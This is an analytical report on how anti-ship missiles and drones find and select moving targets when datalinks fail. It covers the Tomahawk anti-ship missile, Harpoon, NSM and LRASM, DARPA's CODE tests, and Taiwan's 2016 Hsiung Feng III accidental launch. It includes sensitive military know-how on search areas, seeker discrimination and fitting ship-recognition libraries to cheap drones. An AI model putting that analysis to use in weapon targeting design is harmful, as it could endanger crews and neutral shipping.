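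Low antennas limit mesh networks of boats. Two antennas 1 m above the water lose line of sight at about 8 km, so a chain of boats across 1,000 km would need more than a hundred. Each hop also reduces capacity, because a single-frequency radio can't receive and transmit at the same time. A 5-megabit channel therefore carries only about 1.7 megabits over three hops. An aerial repeater, like the one Janes lists for the Magura, avoids most of these problems. At 3,000 m it could extend control from the coast to about 470 km, enough to reach Sevastopol but not Novorossiysk.

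Bossi (2026), in *New STARLINK V5 terminals in Ukraine?*, expects that more types of drone could carry the smaller, lighter Starlink V5 satellite terminal, which would reduce the need for relay aircraft wherever the satellites still work.

### Russia's long-range drones get operators

Russia has used mesh radios in combat on its Gerbera decoys and its Geran attack drones, which are based on the Iranian Shahed. The original Shahed had no operator after launch and flew to stored coordinates, so it was useless against moving targets.

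In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding Chinese-made mesh radios in Gerbera drones. The radios let drones in a group relay video back toward Russia and commands forward through one another. Russia also fitted some Gerans with cameras and radio modems, and operators used these drones to hit trains. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that Russia had set up relay stations in Belarus to control attack drones over northern Ukraine.

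Two drones flying at 3,000 m could have a radio line of sight at up to 451 km, but the limited power of their small radios usually makes the range much shorter. Ukraine can also break the chain by shooting down or jamming the relay drones.

Events ran in the opposite order from the one the four-step argument predicts. Russia had a long-range weapon that worked without a link, wanted to hit moving targets with it, and added a link so that people could steer it. Steering by link is much easier in an air war over land, where nearby Russian and Belarusian territory can host ground stations, than it would be over the Philippine Sea.

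### DARPA's CODE tests

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) took an approach between continuous video and no contact at all. The aircraft exchanged short messages about their positions and what they had found, instead of sending everything to people on the ground. Onboard software divided up the work. If one aircraft detected a radar, the group could assign others to confirm the radar's position from different angles and another to attack. A single commander set the group's objectives, supervised it and could approve the important steps, without having to fly any of the aircraft.

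DARPA reported on a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in November 2018. Up to six real drones flew with as many as 24 simulated ones. They searched for, located and "attacked" targets defended by a simulated air-defence network, including targets that appeared without warning. According to DARPA, the group adapted and continued its mission when testers denied it GPS and communications for extended periods.

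CODE kept a person involved while even a limited link lasted, but when the link failed completely, the aircraft continued the mission according to the commander's earlier intent, without live human direction. A flight test can't determine whether the aircraft should have attacked a newly found target in that situation, because that depends on the rules. The attacks were simulated, the test took place over desert rather than crowded water, and DARPA's announcement included no rate of wrong identifications.

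The number of weapons also limits this approach. At eight seconds per picture over CODE's slow link, one picture from each of 24 weapons takes 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Boats at 78 km/h cover about 4 km in that time, so an operator could look at every target and answer before the boats reached the worst of the jamming. Missiles at 900 km/h cover 48 km, more than the 34 km at which a low-flying missile can first detect a ship's mast. An operator using this link could approve a few missiles individually, but approval for a large salvo would have to come earlier or cover a group of ships.

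### Linked fleets for Taiwan

Plans for the western Pacific combine better links with more onboard software. In November 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced that it had hired some companies to build resilient networks for drones and others to write software that coordinates them in groups. On 24 April 2026 Ukrainian Maguras sank a decommissioned ship off Itbayat, a Philippine island about 150 km south of Taiwan, during the annual US–Philippine exercise Balikatan, according to Defence Blog's *UFORCE confirms Magura drones sank target ship at Balikatan 2026*. Their manufacturer, UFORCE, has signed a preliminary agreement to build the boats in Oregon and South Carolina. TechRadar's *US will build Ukraine’s sea drones* gives the eventual goal as hundreds and potentially thousands a year. If every boat needed continuous video, production on that scale would make the data shortage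 of April 2025 much worse.

Taiwan is testing boats that need less supervision. In July 2026 the American company Shield AI and Taiwan's Thunder Tiger ran several SeaShark boats on Shield AI's Hivemind software in Pingtung, in southern Taiwan. *Shield AI and Thunder Tiger demo autonomous USV swarm in Taiwan* (Liao, 2026) reports that the boats carried out coordinated surveillance without direct human control. Taiwan's Ocean Affairs Council is developing a similar system for aerial drones, to help the coast guard respond to Chinese pressure short of war. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reports that a university team has simulated two fleets of ten drones each and is preparing flight trials over the sea.

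Both Taiwanese projects let software decide where drones go and how they divide a search. The SeaSharks were demonstrated on an observation mission. If a boat can patrol alone and send back one picture when it finds something, a person could still decide whether to attack, as long as the picture gets through.

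## The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile: moving targets and long flights

In 1982 the US Navy began arming its ships with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which flew over the horizon, searched for a Soviet warship and attacked it without any link to an operator. The missile had to search because the target ship moved while the missile was in flight, not because an enemy was jamming communications. Its history helps to show whether a moving target is enough, on its own, to require a weapon that selects its own target.

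### How far a ship can get

A building will still be in the same place when the missile arrives. A ship could be anywhere within reach of the spot where someone last saw it. If v is the ship's speed and t is the time since that sighting, the ship is somewhere in a circle of radius vt, which gives an area of uncertainty of

A = π(vt)²

Both the age of the report at launch and the flight time count towards t. Suppose that a ship capable of 30 knots is 300 nautical miles (nm), or 556 km, away. A missile flying at 500 knots, roughly the Tomahawk's speed, takes 0.6 hours to get there. If the report is fresh, the ship can have moved 30 × 0.6 = 18 nm, so the area is π × 18², or about 1,000 square nm. An older report or a slower weapon makes it much larger:

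| Weapon | Report at launch | Time t | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-knot missile | Fresh | 36 min | 18 nm | 1,000 square nm |
| 500-knot missile | 30 minutes old | 66 min | 33 nm | 3,400 square nm |
| 100-knot drone | Fresh | 3 h | 90 nm | 25,000 square nm |

The drone flies at a fifth of the missile's speed, so with a fresh report it must search 25 times the area, more than twice the size of Taiwan. Cheap, slow drones therefore need onboard search much more than fast missiles do. Range matters as much as speed. The search area is about 530 square nm for a ship 80 km from the drone's launch site, but more than 500,000 square nm for a drone flying from Guam to the waters off Taiwan.

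The sighted position also has some error. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) adds that error to the circle's radius, so an error of 10 nm would raise the smallest area in the table from 1,000 to about 2,500 square nm. The circle covers every direction the ship could have taken, but several sightings can narrow the area. If they show the ship moving at 25 to 30 knots on a course known to within 20 degrees either way, after 36 minutes it must be in a curved strip of only about 35 square nm, provided it hasn't turned. The Submarine Review's *C2T of the Antiship Tomahawk Missile*, an essay from the 1980s, argued for this reason that crews should fire at tracked ships and aim for where those ships would be.

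### A missile that went looking

The Navy first planned a range of 140 miles for the missile. According to Holland's *Outlaw Shark*, Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the project, extended the range because Soviet anti-ship missiles could reach 250 miles. The longer flight gave the target more time to move, so the missile needed a programme to search for it. Locke modelled the programme on the searches scout bombers flew at the Battle of Midway in 1942, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed the search patterns in 1975.

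Going by the accounts of Hatch, Luber and Walker, in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, and of the technical history *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an attack ran roughly like this:

1. The ship's weapon control system combined reports on the target and other shipping, selected a search pattern and calculated the chance of success.
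2. The missile flew toward the expected position.
3. Some distance short of it, the missile began to weave from side to side. A passive receiver listened for enemy radars, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship.
4. The missile skimmed the waves toward that ship. It could climb briefly for a better fix, or turn to strike from an unexpected side.

In a December 1976 test, a missile flew 175 nm toward its target and another 173 nm in a search pattern before it found the ship, 240 nm from the launch point. It had flown 45% farther than the straight-line distance. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* estimates that the need to search cut the missile's useful range from 450 nm to about 250 nm.

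Searching also gave up surprise. The Submarine Review's essay objected that a missile circling with its radar on was far easier to mislead or shoot down. The passive receiver avoided this problem, and it could also help identify the right ship by detecting the kind of radar that ship carried. But it worked only if the ship was transmitting, so it would have been useless against a ship under emission control, although Naval Gazing notes that ships tend to switch on their radars when they detect incoming missiles.

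### What the firing ship had to know

The missile could fly well beyond the range of the firing ship's sensors, so someone else had to find the target. The crew also had to know about other vessels nearby, because the missile might come across one of them first. In the Outlaw Shark project, the Navy fed reports from satellites, patrol aircraft, direction finders and underwater listening arrays into terminals on ships and submarines. The terminals combined the reports into tracks, which a crew could use to plan a flight that was likely to bring the target into the seeker's view and unlikely to bring in a merchant ship.

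In one exercise a submarine received a report as little as six minutes after the detection, which was unusually fast. Hess and Holland write in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that in exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s, reports typically took 20 minutes or more, updates came once or twice an hour, and the sensors missed some of the ships near the target. With hourly updates and a 20-minute delay, the latest report can be 80 minutes old at launch. If the missile then flies for half an hour, a 30-knot ship could be anywhere in an area of about 9,500 square nautical miles.

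GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), written for Congress, called ship identification "especially weak" and said that nobody had ever officially approved the need for the Tomahawk anti-ship missile. It put the cost at about $4.4 million per missile, five times the cost of the shorter-range Harpoon.

### Why the Navy withdrew it

The Navy took the last of these missiles off its warships in 1994, according to CSIS, without ever having fired one in combat. A common explanation is that commanders did not trust it to find the right ship. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on the missile, told Paul Scharre for *Army of None* (2018) that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The area where the target might be grew during the flight, and the missile could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant ship in its path. It might also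 find no ship at all, wasting a missile that a commander with only a few might need the next day.

A simulation from the 1980s supports McGrath. Naval Gazing reports that 17 of the 139 missiles (12%) hit the intended ship, while the Navy's goal was 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, and eight hit neutral ones.

The timing fits this explanation less well, because the Navy kept the missile while targeting was poor and withdrew it after targeting had improved. According to Hess and Holland, a new satellite system in the second half of the 1980s delivered reports within seconds, covered neutral as well as hostile ships, and updated their positions often enough to track them. Hess had worked on over-the-horizon targeting, so he had a stake in its success. The U.S. Naval Institute's 2016 history of the Tomahawk still says that identifying and targeting ships at such distances was beyond the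 fleet at the time. Hess and Holland also write that by the time the fleet had all the new equipment, the Soviet Union was sending far fewer surface warships to distant waters and the Navy had converted most of its Tomahawks to attack land targets.

The missile also had powerful opponents from the start. Engel writes in *The Politics of Naval Innovation* that the admirals who ran carrier aviation did not want it because it threatened the role of their aircraft. In 1973 even its supporters admitted that they had no urgent military need for it.

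Distrust was probably a real reason not to fire the missile in a crisis, but by Scharre's account, the risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet navy. Once such a war became unlikely, there was no longer a situation in which commanders might have used the missile, while the land-attack version had just succeeded against Iraq.

### Alternatives to onboard search

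When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a datalink, so that someone could tell the missile where the ship had gone. The Soviet navy already did this with spotter aircraft, but the US Navy's emphasis on stealth ruled it out for American submarines. Using a faster missile or firing from closer also shrinks the area. The table compares these options for the same 30-knot ship, with areas in square nm. The position is either fresh or 30 minutes old when the missile receives it.

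| Attack | Fresh position | Position 30 minutes old | If the link fails in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 knots, from 300 nm | 1,000 | 3,400 | No effect |
| 2,000 knots, from 300 nm | 64 | 1,200 | No effect |
| 500 knots, from 60 nm | 41 | 1,100 | No effect |
| 500 knots, from 300 nm, with a new position sent when the missile is 50 nm from the ship | 28 | 1,000 | The missile uses the last position it received |

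Updates shrink the search area most, and a link that fails partway through the flight can still have reduced it substantially. If the missile receives a fresh position halfway and then loses contact, it has a quarter of the original area left to search. A 100-knot drone that gets a fresh position 50 nm from the ship has about 700 square nm to search, less than a missile five times as fast that gets no update.

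A faster missile or a shorter firing range still helps if the datalink is lost, but neither helps much when the report of the ship's position is old. Firing from closer also endangers the launcher. All of these approaches require someone to keep watching the ship, so an enemy who blinds satellites and drives off patrol aircraft can force weapons to search even if their datalinks work.

Another option that needs no link is to fire several weapons side by side. If each can detect ships in a strip 20 nm wide, two 500-knot missiles can sweep the whole area when the report is fresh, and four can do it when the report is half an hour old. It would take nine 100-knot drones for the fresh report and eleven for the older one. Four TASMs would have cost nearly $18 million, and GAO warned that firing in salvos would require more missiles at a time when the Navy was planning to buy fewer. Spreading the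 missiles out also weakens the attack. Nyland (1979), in *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, argued that missiles have to arrive together to overwhelm a ship's defences. He also calculated that confusion over which ship was which limited such attacks more than the defences did, and firing a salvo does not reduce that confusion.

### When a search becomes a choice

A machine can search for a ship while a person decides whether it is the right one. *OTH Targeting* proposed sending a reusable drone to sweep the area with brief bursts of radar, 17 minutes apart. The drone would relay the results to a Harrier jet outside the range of the target's air defences. Analysts would pick out the most likely contacts and send the drone for a closer look, and the launching ship would fire a Tomahawk only after they had identified the target. The author, Commander Cuccias, admitted that this would not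 work in a violent storm or with 100 ships in the area.

With the same software, the TASM could either reacquire a target or select one on its own, depending on which other ships were nearby. If the intended ship was the only one in the area, the missile found the target an officer had already chosen. If there was a second ship and the seeker couldn't tell them apart, the missile selected one of them.

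The larger the area, the less likely the target is to be the only ship in it. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square nm, the chance that the target is alone is e^(−A/1,000), where A is the area in square nm. For the 500-knot missile, this chance is 36% with a fresh report and 3% with one half an hour old. The 100-knot drone would have about 25 other ships in its area and practically no chance of finding its target alone. Real ships bunch together in shipping lanes, so a weapon would do better than these figures in empty ocean and worse in a busy strait.

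A better seeker can make up for a large search area. If it can recognise a particular ship, it is still reacquiring its target even after a long search. Holland describes how the Navy learned to match small differences in radar signals to particular ships, using specially equipped aircraft, ships and submarines. A seeker that recognises only a class of ship chooses among sister ships, and one that recognises only a large radar echo may choose a freighter. Newer missiles such as LRASM carry several kinds of sensor to narrow the choice.

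An essay in The Submarine Review describes what it presents as an attack on one known ship. A submarine crew hears a fast warship that could be an enemy cruiser seen leaving port two days earlier. They know its direction but not its distance, so they fire a Tomahawk along an adjusted bearing with its seeker on for the whole flight. According to the essay, the missile has a good chance of hitting the cruiser at 60, 120 or even 180 miles. But if the seeker covers a strip 20 nm wide, the missile searches up to 3,600 square nm, and any ship it meets before the cruiser may become the target.

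The missile's success rate in the 1980s simulation also depends on which target the officer had selected. If it was one particular ship, 12% of the missiles succeeded. If it was the whole enemy group, half succeeded (70 of 139), and the missile might have counted as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's present definition. The eight hits on neutral ships are mistakes in both cases.

Cheap drones weaken McGrath's objection about wasted missiles, and Scharre points out that a reusable drone can fly home if it finds nothing. But drones increase the danger to merchant ships, because a slow drone has a larger area to search and will come across more of them.

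The Navy is buying an anti-ship Tomahawk again. The new version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, reached early operational capability in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers* describes its sensor as passive. Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* reports that the missile can take guidance from outside sensors on the way or use its own seeker, and then homes in within a defined area of uncertainty. It belongs to the Block V family, which NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, says can receive target updates in flight. The Navy has therefore added the link that the TASM lacked and kept an onboard seeker. NAVAIR wants the seeker to find and attack moving ships "even in large groups", as quoted in Shephard's *US Navy confirms Q2 FY2026 contract award for Tomahawk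 Block V modernisation*. A missile trying to find its assigned ship again is most likely to end up choosing its own target when ships are grouped together. There is little public evidence of how well this missile can tell the ships in a group apart. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that it had no operational tests in fiscal year 2024.

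## From Harpoon to LRASM: how anti-ship missiles tell ships apart

A missile that can recognise the ship a person picked can search a crowded area alone without choosing its own target. CNAS (2021) dates the first combat use of an autonomous radar-guided anti-ship bomb, the US Navy's Bat, to 1945. But the Bat homed on radar echoes, which give little information about the kind of ship that reflected them.

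### A radar that switches on near the target

Harpoon, the US Navy's standard anti-ship missile since 1977, also homes on echoes. It flies about 140 km when a ship launches it, and FAS's *AGM-84 Harpoon* says its makers designed it to sink warships in the open ocean. The technical history *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon* describes an attack by the early versions, which goes roughly like this:

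1. The crew gives the missile the target's range and bearing. Aircrews also choose one of four search patterns, according to the Navy training outline CNATRA's *Curriculum Outline of Instruction* (2002).
2. The missile flies low toward the expected position, using instruments that sense its own motion.
3. At a set distance from that position, the radar in its nose switches on and searches.
4. The radar locks on to a ship and the missile flies into it. If the radar finds nothing, the missile destroys itself.

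None of these steps checks what kind of ship returned the echo, so the crew has to know where the target is and what else is nearby. Switching the radar on late gives an enemy less chance to deceive it, but the crew needs a more precise target position.

If the crew knows only the target's direction, it can use a bearing-only launch. The radar then searches from the start of the flight, up to 45 degrees to either side.

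For example, suppose the radar can detect ships 10 nm ahead and the target is 60 nm away. At 855 km/h the flight takes about eight minutes, in which a 30-knot ship can move 3.9 nm. If the radar switches on 6 nm short of the ship's expected position, it searches an area of about 79 square nm that includes everywhere the ship might be. In a bearing-only launch, it searches about 790 square nm on the way. If there is on average one other ship per 1,000 square nm, as in the Tomahawk example, the chance that the radar detects no other ship is 92% when it switches on near the expected position and 46% in a bearing-only launch.

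A launch by range and bearing is more likely to miss altogether. If the report is half an hour old, the ship could be 19 nm from its expected position, almost twice this radar's range. The Navy planned to convert older Harpoons to fly a cloverleaf-shaped search when they find nothing at first, which makes a missile less likely to be wasted but more likely to hit the wrong ship.

In 2017, Navy aircraft received a Harpoon version with a two-way datalink to the operator and an option to abort the attack. The first Harpoons, which entered service 40 years earlier, had neither.

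### Matching a picture

An infrared camera lets an operator or software recognise a ship by its shape. In 1988 the Navy received the first SLAM missiles, which combined a Harpoon body with such a camera and a datalink. An operator in an aircraft steered the missile by the camera picture for the last 60 seconds of flight. By 2002 the Navy had a version whose software compared the picture with a stored reference image and found the target without help, although the operator could take over at any time.

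FAS lists the expected benefits as better results in cluttered scenes, in poor weather and against countermeasures. The Navy's reasons for automating this step therefore had little to do with losing the link, which the missile still had.

The Naval Strike Missile (NSM), from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, does the same with ships at sea. Norway's navy first deployed it in 2012. Its camera only receives heat radiation, so the search does not give the missile away as a radar would. Slides from NDIA (2014), an American defence industry association, describe how planners prepare the stored shapes for the JSM, a sister missile for aircraft:

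- They start with a photograph, a line drawing, a silhouette or an infrared image. A picture from a published reference book such as Jane's will do.
- Software helps them mark the outline of the ship and its waterline.
- They choose the aim point and the fuze setting, and store the result in a library.

Kongsberg (2023) says the crew can set recognition criteria before launch that are as specific as a single ship class. A director at the company told Warrior Maven that the missile identifies its designated ship in a group by class and "will attack only that target". Both descriptions come from the manufacturer, and neither includes a misidentification rate.

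The angle of approach strongly affects how much the camera can recognise. If its picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 5 degrees, each pixel spans 1.4 m at 10 km. A destroyer 150 m long and 20 m wide is then about 110 pixels across from the side but only 15 from the front. Planners can route the missile to approach from the side, but the ship may turn.

Cloud and fog also block infrared cameras much more than radar. Boeing used this as a selling point when it offered an improved Harpoon, at about $1.2 million each, as an alternative to the NSM, according to the encyclopaedia entry *AGM 84*. The US Navy chose the NSM for its littoral combat ships.

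### What LRASM carries

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), built by Lockheed Martin, adds a sensor that detects the target's radio and radar signals. DARPA and the Navy's research office began the programme in 2009, partly in response to communications denial. In *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), DARPA described the aim as reducing dependence on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS under electronic attack.

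Its main parts are public, though their performance is not:

- A GPS receiver hardened against jamming, together with inertial navigation, brings the missile to the right area.
- A datalink can bring it a newer target position while the link lasts.
- A radio-frequency sensor from BAE Systems detects the target. Defense Media Network's *LRASM* describes it as passive.
- An infrared camera confirms the ship at close range and steers the missile to a chosen point on it.

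The trade press disagrees about whether LRASM also searches with its own radar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build sensor fusion anti-ship missile blending satellite navigation* (2024) lists an onboard radar among the missile's sources of targeting data. The manufacturer's page, BAE Systems' *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) RF Sensor*, does not settle the question.

### From a rough position to one ship

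In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a Lockheed Martin video of a simulated attack. A satellite finds a group of enemy warships. A sailor on an American destroyer fires two missiles at the enemy cruiser, and a fighter pilot fires a third at one of the enemy destroyers. The missiles stay in contact by direct radio and then by satellite until they enter an area where neither communications nor GPS works. There they follow their planned route and steer around air defences they detect.

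One missile's sensors then pick up five ships. The area that could contain the cruiser shrinks until only three of them are inside it. The missile compares those three with its stored criteria and finds one match. It drops to just above the water, checks the ship again and attacks.

The video does not explain how the missile narrows the area, but its radio sensor could help in two ways. Like the older Tomahawk's receiver, the sensor could recognise the kind of radar a ship carries. It could also take several bearings on the same radar as the missile flies. A missile passing 50 km from a ship at 250 m/s moves 15 km in a minute. Two bearings taken a minute apart, each with an error of one degree, would place the ship within a patch roughly 1 km wide and 4 km deep.

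Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that LRASM approaches at medium altitude before it descends. A missile at 3,000 m could detect a radar on a 25 m mast from about 245 km, according to the horizon formula.

This method fails if the target keeps silent. Against the *Midway* group of 1982, which used only radars like those on merchant ships, a radio sensor might have classified the group's ships as merchant ships. The missile would then have had to rely on its camera, which probably covers far less sea.

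### The flight tests of 2013 to 2015

On 27 August 2013 a B-1 bomber released a prototype LRASM over the Point Mugu test range off California. The missile followed a planned route for about half the distance and then switched to its own sensors. Three unmanned ships, each 260 feet (79 m) long, were moving in the target area. Defense Media Network reports that the ships carried transmitters imitating enemy ships' radars, and stacked containers to make them look like escort vessels.

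The missile detected all three, attacked the assigned one and hit within several feet of the planned point. Its warhead was inert. Artie Mabbett, DARPA's programme manager, said that it "only engaged to one we had told it to".

The test showed that the missile could reacquire a target, but it is a weak measure of reliability. A missile choosing at random among the three ships would have hit the right one a third of the time. All three ships were also transmitting, which favors a sensor that detects radar signals, and the published accounts mention no neutral vessels.

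DARPA's programme page, *LRASM*, lists a second successful flight in 2013 and a third in February 2015 but does not describe their targets. Even if the missile identified the right ship all three times, that would be weak evidence that it does so reliably, because a missile that is right only 37% of the time would get three out of three in about one in 20 sets of three flights.

### Why "autonomous" became "semi-autonomous"

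In 2013 DARPA called the planned missile "autonomous". Markoff (2014) reported in the New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* that after breaking off contact with its operators, the missile had "decided which of three ships to attack". US officials denied that it was an autonomous weapon, but outside experts disagreed, according to The Week's *The U.S. military is testing missiles that can steer themselves*.

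According to Scharre, Lockheed Martin had used "autonomous" three times in its online description. After the Times article, it changed this to "semiautonomous" in several places, and later it dropped that word too. DARPA also uses "semi-autonomous" on its programme page, as does the Navy in NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*.

The timing suggests that Lockheed Martin was reacting to the publicity. Pentagon policy had distinguished the two categories since 2012, but DARPA still wrote "autonomous" in 2013. Scharre presumes that only the wording changed, not the missile.

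The new word may still be more accurate. DARPA's 2013 text used "autonomous" to describe how the missile detected the ship and guided itself, while critics took it to mean that the missile chose its target. Mabbett's statement that his team had assigned the test ship beforehand contradicts that reading. Scharre reaches the same conclusion from the video, in which people choose the cruiser before launch and the missile only has to find it again.

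His conclusion fits everything the public has seen the missile do, but it doesn't settle what else the missile could do. Lockheed Martin says LRASM can "find and destroy its predefined target", which, as Scharre notes, could mean one particular ship or any ship of a given kind. Defense Media Network describes it as a weapon for hitting "specific types of enemy shipping", potentially even individual ships. Mabbett also said the missile needed little advance knowledge.

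If a crew can load criteria that match any destroyer, then whether a person chooses the ship depends partly on the mission data, which an arms inspector could not see by looking at the missile. Software updates also make inspection harder. Naval News' *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors* (2026) reports that BAE Systems has improved the radio sensor without changing any hardware.

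### In service and in stock

BAE Systems first fielded its sensor in 2018, so a weapon meant to find moving ships after losing its link existed four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the drone war that followed. Its designers accepted the first and third steps of the argument, that links fail and targets move, and designed it to reacquire its target.

That answer depends on someone finding the enemy group and choosing a ship before launch, as the satellite and the sailor do in the video. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan assumes that live tracks of valuable ships will be unavailable. LRASM does not solve that problem, although its sensors can tolerate a rougher initial estimate of the target's position than Harpoon's radar can.

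The missile has since moved from small batches to mass production. On 1 December 2026, the US Navy announced that it had received its 500th LRASM (Dimitratos, 2026, *LRASM*). The US Air Force plans to buy up to 11,200 LRASMs and closely related JASSM land-attack missiles over the next five to seven years. All three American bomber types are getting the missile, most recently the B-52 (Newdick, 2026, *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*). The Navy finished a first phase of flight tests of the missile on its F-35C fighter in April 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program*).

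LRASM's exact range is secret. Dimitratos gives Lockheed Martin's figure as 320 to 480 km and says that a version under development should reach about 1,000 km. Because ships can move farther during a longer flight, that version will need either better sensors or more updates on the way.

Combat has so far added little public evidence about how often LRASM picks the right ship when enemies hide and neutral ships pass by. American forces destroyed 50 Iranian naval vessels in the first ten days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles*. But CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* finds that they used LRASM, the NSM and the anti-ship Tomahawk only in small numbers or not at all.

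### Putting such a seeker on a cheap drone

Even the older missiles are expensive by drone standards. FAS puts Harpoon's production cost at about $475,000 per missile. Ukraine's terminal-guidance modules cost $70, but they have no library to compare a target with. A cheap drone that recognises ships would need something between the two in price and capability.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the Navy had image matching on a missile in 2002 and small drones now carry far more powerful processors. The camera can also be small. A lens 2 cm wide, imaging heat radiation at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, can separate details about 3 m apart at 5 km. A 150 m ship seen from the side would span about 50 resolvable points, which may be enough to tell a landing ship from a container ship.

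A slow drone also has more time to observe the ship. At 180 km/h it covers those 5 km in 100 seconds, while a missile at 900 km/h covers them in 20. The ship's gunners get the same extra time to shoot the drone down.

A library for identifying ships is easy to start, because navies cannot hide the shapes of their ships and published photographs are good enough. Data on radar signals is much harder to get because governments guard it. They may also be unwilling to load their best data onto thousands of drones, some of which the enemy will recover.

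A library of shapes has a further weakness against an invasion fleet that includes requisitioned ferries, because a requisitioned ferry looks the same as a sister ship carrying passengers. To tell them apart, the drone would need information about where each ship came from or what it was doing.

Bad weather affects cheap cameras most. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which a dark object seen against the horizon keeps only 2% of its contrast. At half that distance, a dark ship keeps about 14%. In 5 km visibility, an ordinary camera might have to come within 2 or 3 km to recognise a ship. A thermal camera does better in haze, but neither works in thick fog. Adding a radar would help find ships in fog, but it would add weight, and the enemy could detect its transmissions.

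The cheapest weapons are slow drones, which have more sea to search than LRASM does. They therefore need to tell ships apart at least as well as LRASM, but their sensors are weaker.

In American forces' first known combat use of sea drones, three Corsair boats hit a ship and submarine maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base on 12 July 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). The attack did not require the boats to recognise a ship.

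## Missiles that hit the wrong ship: the Hsiung Feng III accident and others

On 1 July 2016, the crew of a Taiwanese patrol ship in harbour accidentally launched an anti-ship missile. It flew about 74 km, hit a Taiwanese fishing boat and killed the captain. Nobody had aimed it at the boat or any other real ship. Taiwan's investigators published an unusually detailed account of the launch, so the accident is good evidence of how a simple seeker behaves when nobody has picked a target or can call the missile back.

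### How a drill became a launch

The ship was the *Jin Chiang*, a 500-tonne vessel at the Zuoying naval base in the city of Kaohsiung, due for its yearly evaluation that morning. It carried the Hsiung Feng III, Taiwan's own supersonic anti-ship missile. The fullest timeline is in the Control Yuan's *彈劾案文*, the impeachment text that Taiwan's watchdog over public officials issued against nine officers and staff:

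1. At about 06:20 sailors connected simulators to two of the four missile positions. A launch order sent to a simulator fires nothing.
2. Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu believed that the inspectors would want the whole system ready. He sent for four safety connectors, the plugs that let a launch order reach a missile, although two would have been enough for the simulators. The other two went onto live missiles.
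3. The control panel then showed a fault, and Chen had all four connectors taken off. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun came across them in the radar room and put them back on.
4. Once the panel worked again, shortly after 08:05, Chen tested the circuits in combat mode. He told Kao to enter two simulated targets, then left the room for five to seven minutes to report the repair and get a drink of water.
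5. Kao, now alone, practised the launch procedure without noticing that the console was still in combat mode. Missile number 3 left its launcher at 08:15.

Kao had picked an attack mode that uses two missiles, and the system itself assigned numbers 1 and 3, according to the Control Yuan's investigation report (*調查報告*). Number 1 was a simulator. The Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016) reports the ministry's finding that a simulation device stopped one of the two launches.

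On the day of the accident, a ministry source told Defense News (2016) that Kao had switched the console from simulation to combat mode, but the ministry and the Control Yuan both later reported that Chen had set it to combat mode. The console also restarts in whichever mode it was last in, so it can start in combat mode without anyone selecting it.

Chen's misunderstanding was also an old one. The Control Yuan found that crews on two ships of this class had for years plugged connectors into live missiles during their evaluations, and that the inspectors had never objected. Almost six years after first fitting the missile to the class, the navy still had no drill manual for it. Kao was also working on about four hours of sleep.

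### Two minutes in which nobody could stop it

Kao pressed "cancel" on the screen as soon as the missile launched, but it had no effect. The missile flew for about two minutes. That is consistent with CSIS's *Hsiung Feng III*, which lists a speed of 680 to 780 m/s. Covering 74 km at that speed takes 95 to 109 seconds, plus a little for acceleration.

The missile flew to the location the crew had entered. *Probe after missile blunder in Strait* (Taipei Times, 2016) describes a navy chart that put the simulated target in the Taiwan Strait, northwest of the harbour and southeast of the Penghu islands. The fishing boat *Hsiang Li Sheng* was in the same waters. There the missile "automatically searched for a target", according to the Taipei Times report on the 2017 trial. This fits the missile's published design, in which a radar seeker switches on near the end of the flight, as in Harpoon. The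 navy has not released the seeker's data, so outsiders can't tell what other vessels were in its search area or why it locked on to the fishing boat.

The seeker worked correctly in the narrow sense that its radar searched for a ship near a given position and found one. A crew is supposed to choose the ship before the missile searches for it, but here the chosen ship was imaginary, so the search selected a real one by default. The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile* infers that the missile treated the boat like any military target, and contrasts the Hsiung Feng III with newer missiles that compare a ship with stored images.

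The ministry source told Defense News he was surprised that the missile had hit a carbon-fibre boat, which reflects little radar energy. If the seeker required a minimum echo strength before accepting a target, that minimum must have been low. Raising it would protect fishing boats, but the missile would also ignore some warships, because navies build them to reflect as little radar energy as possible.

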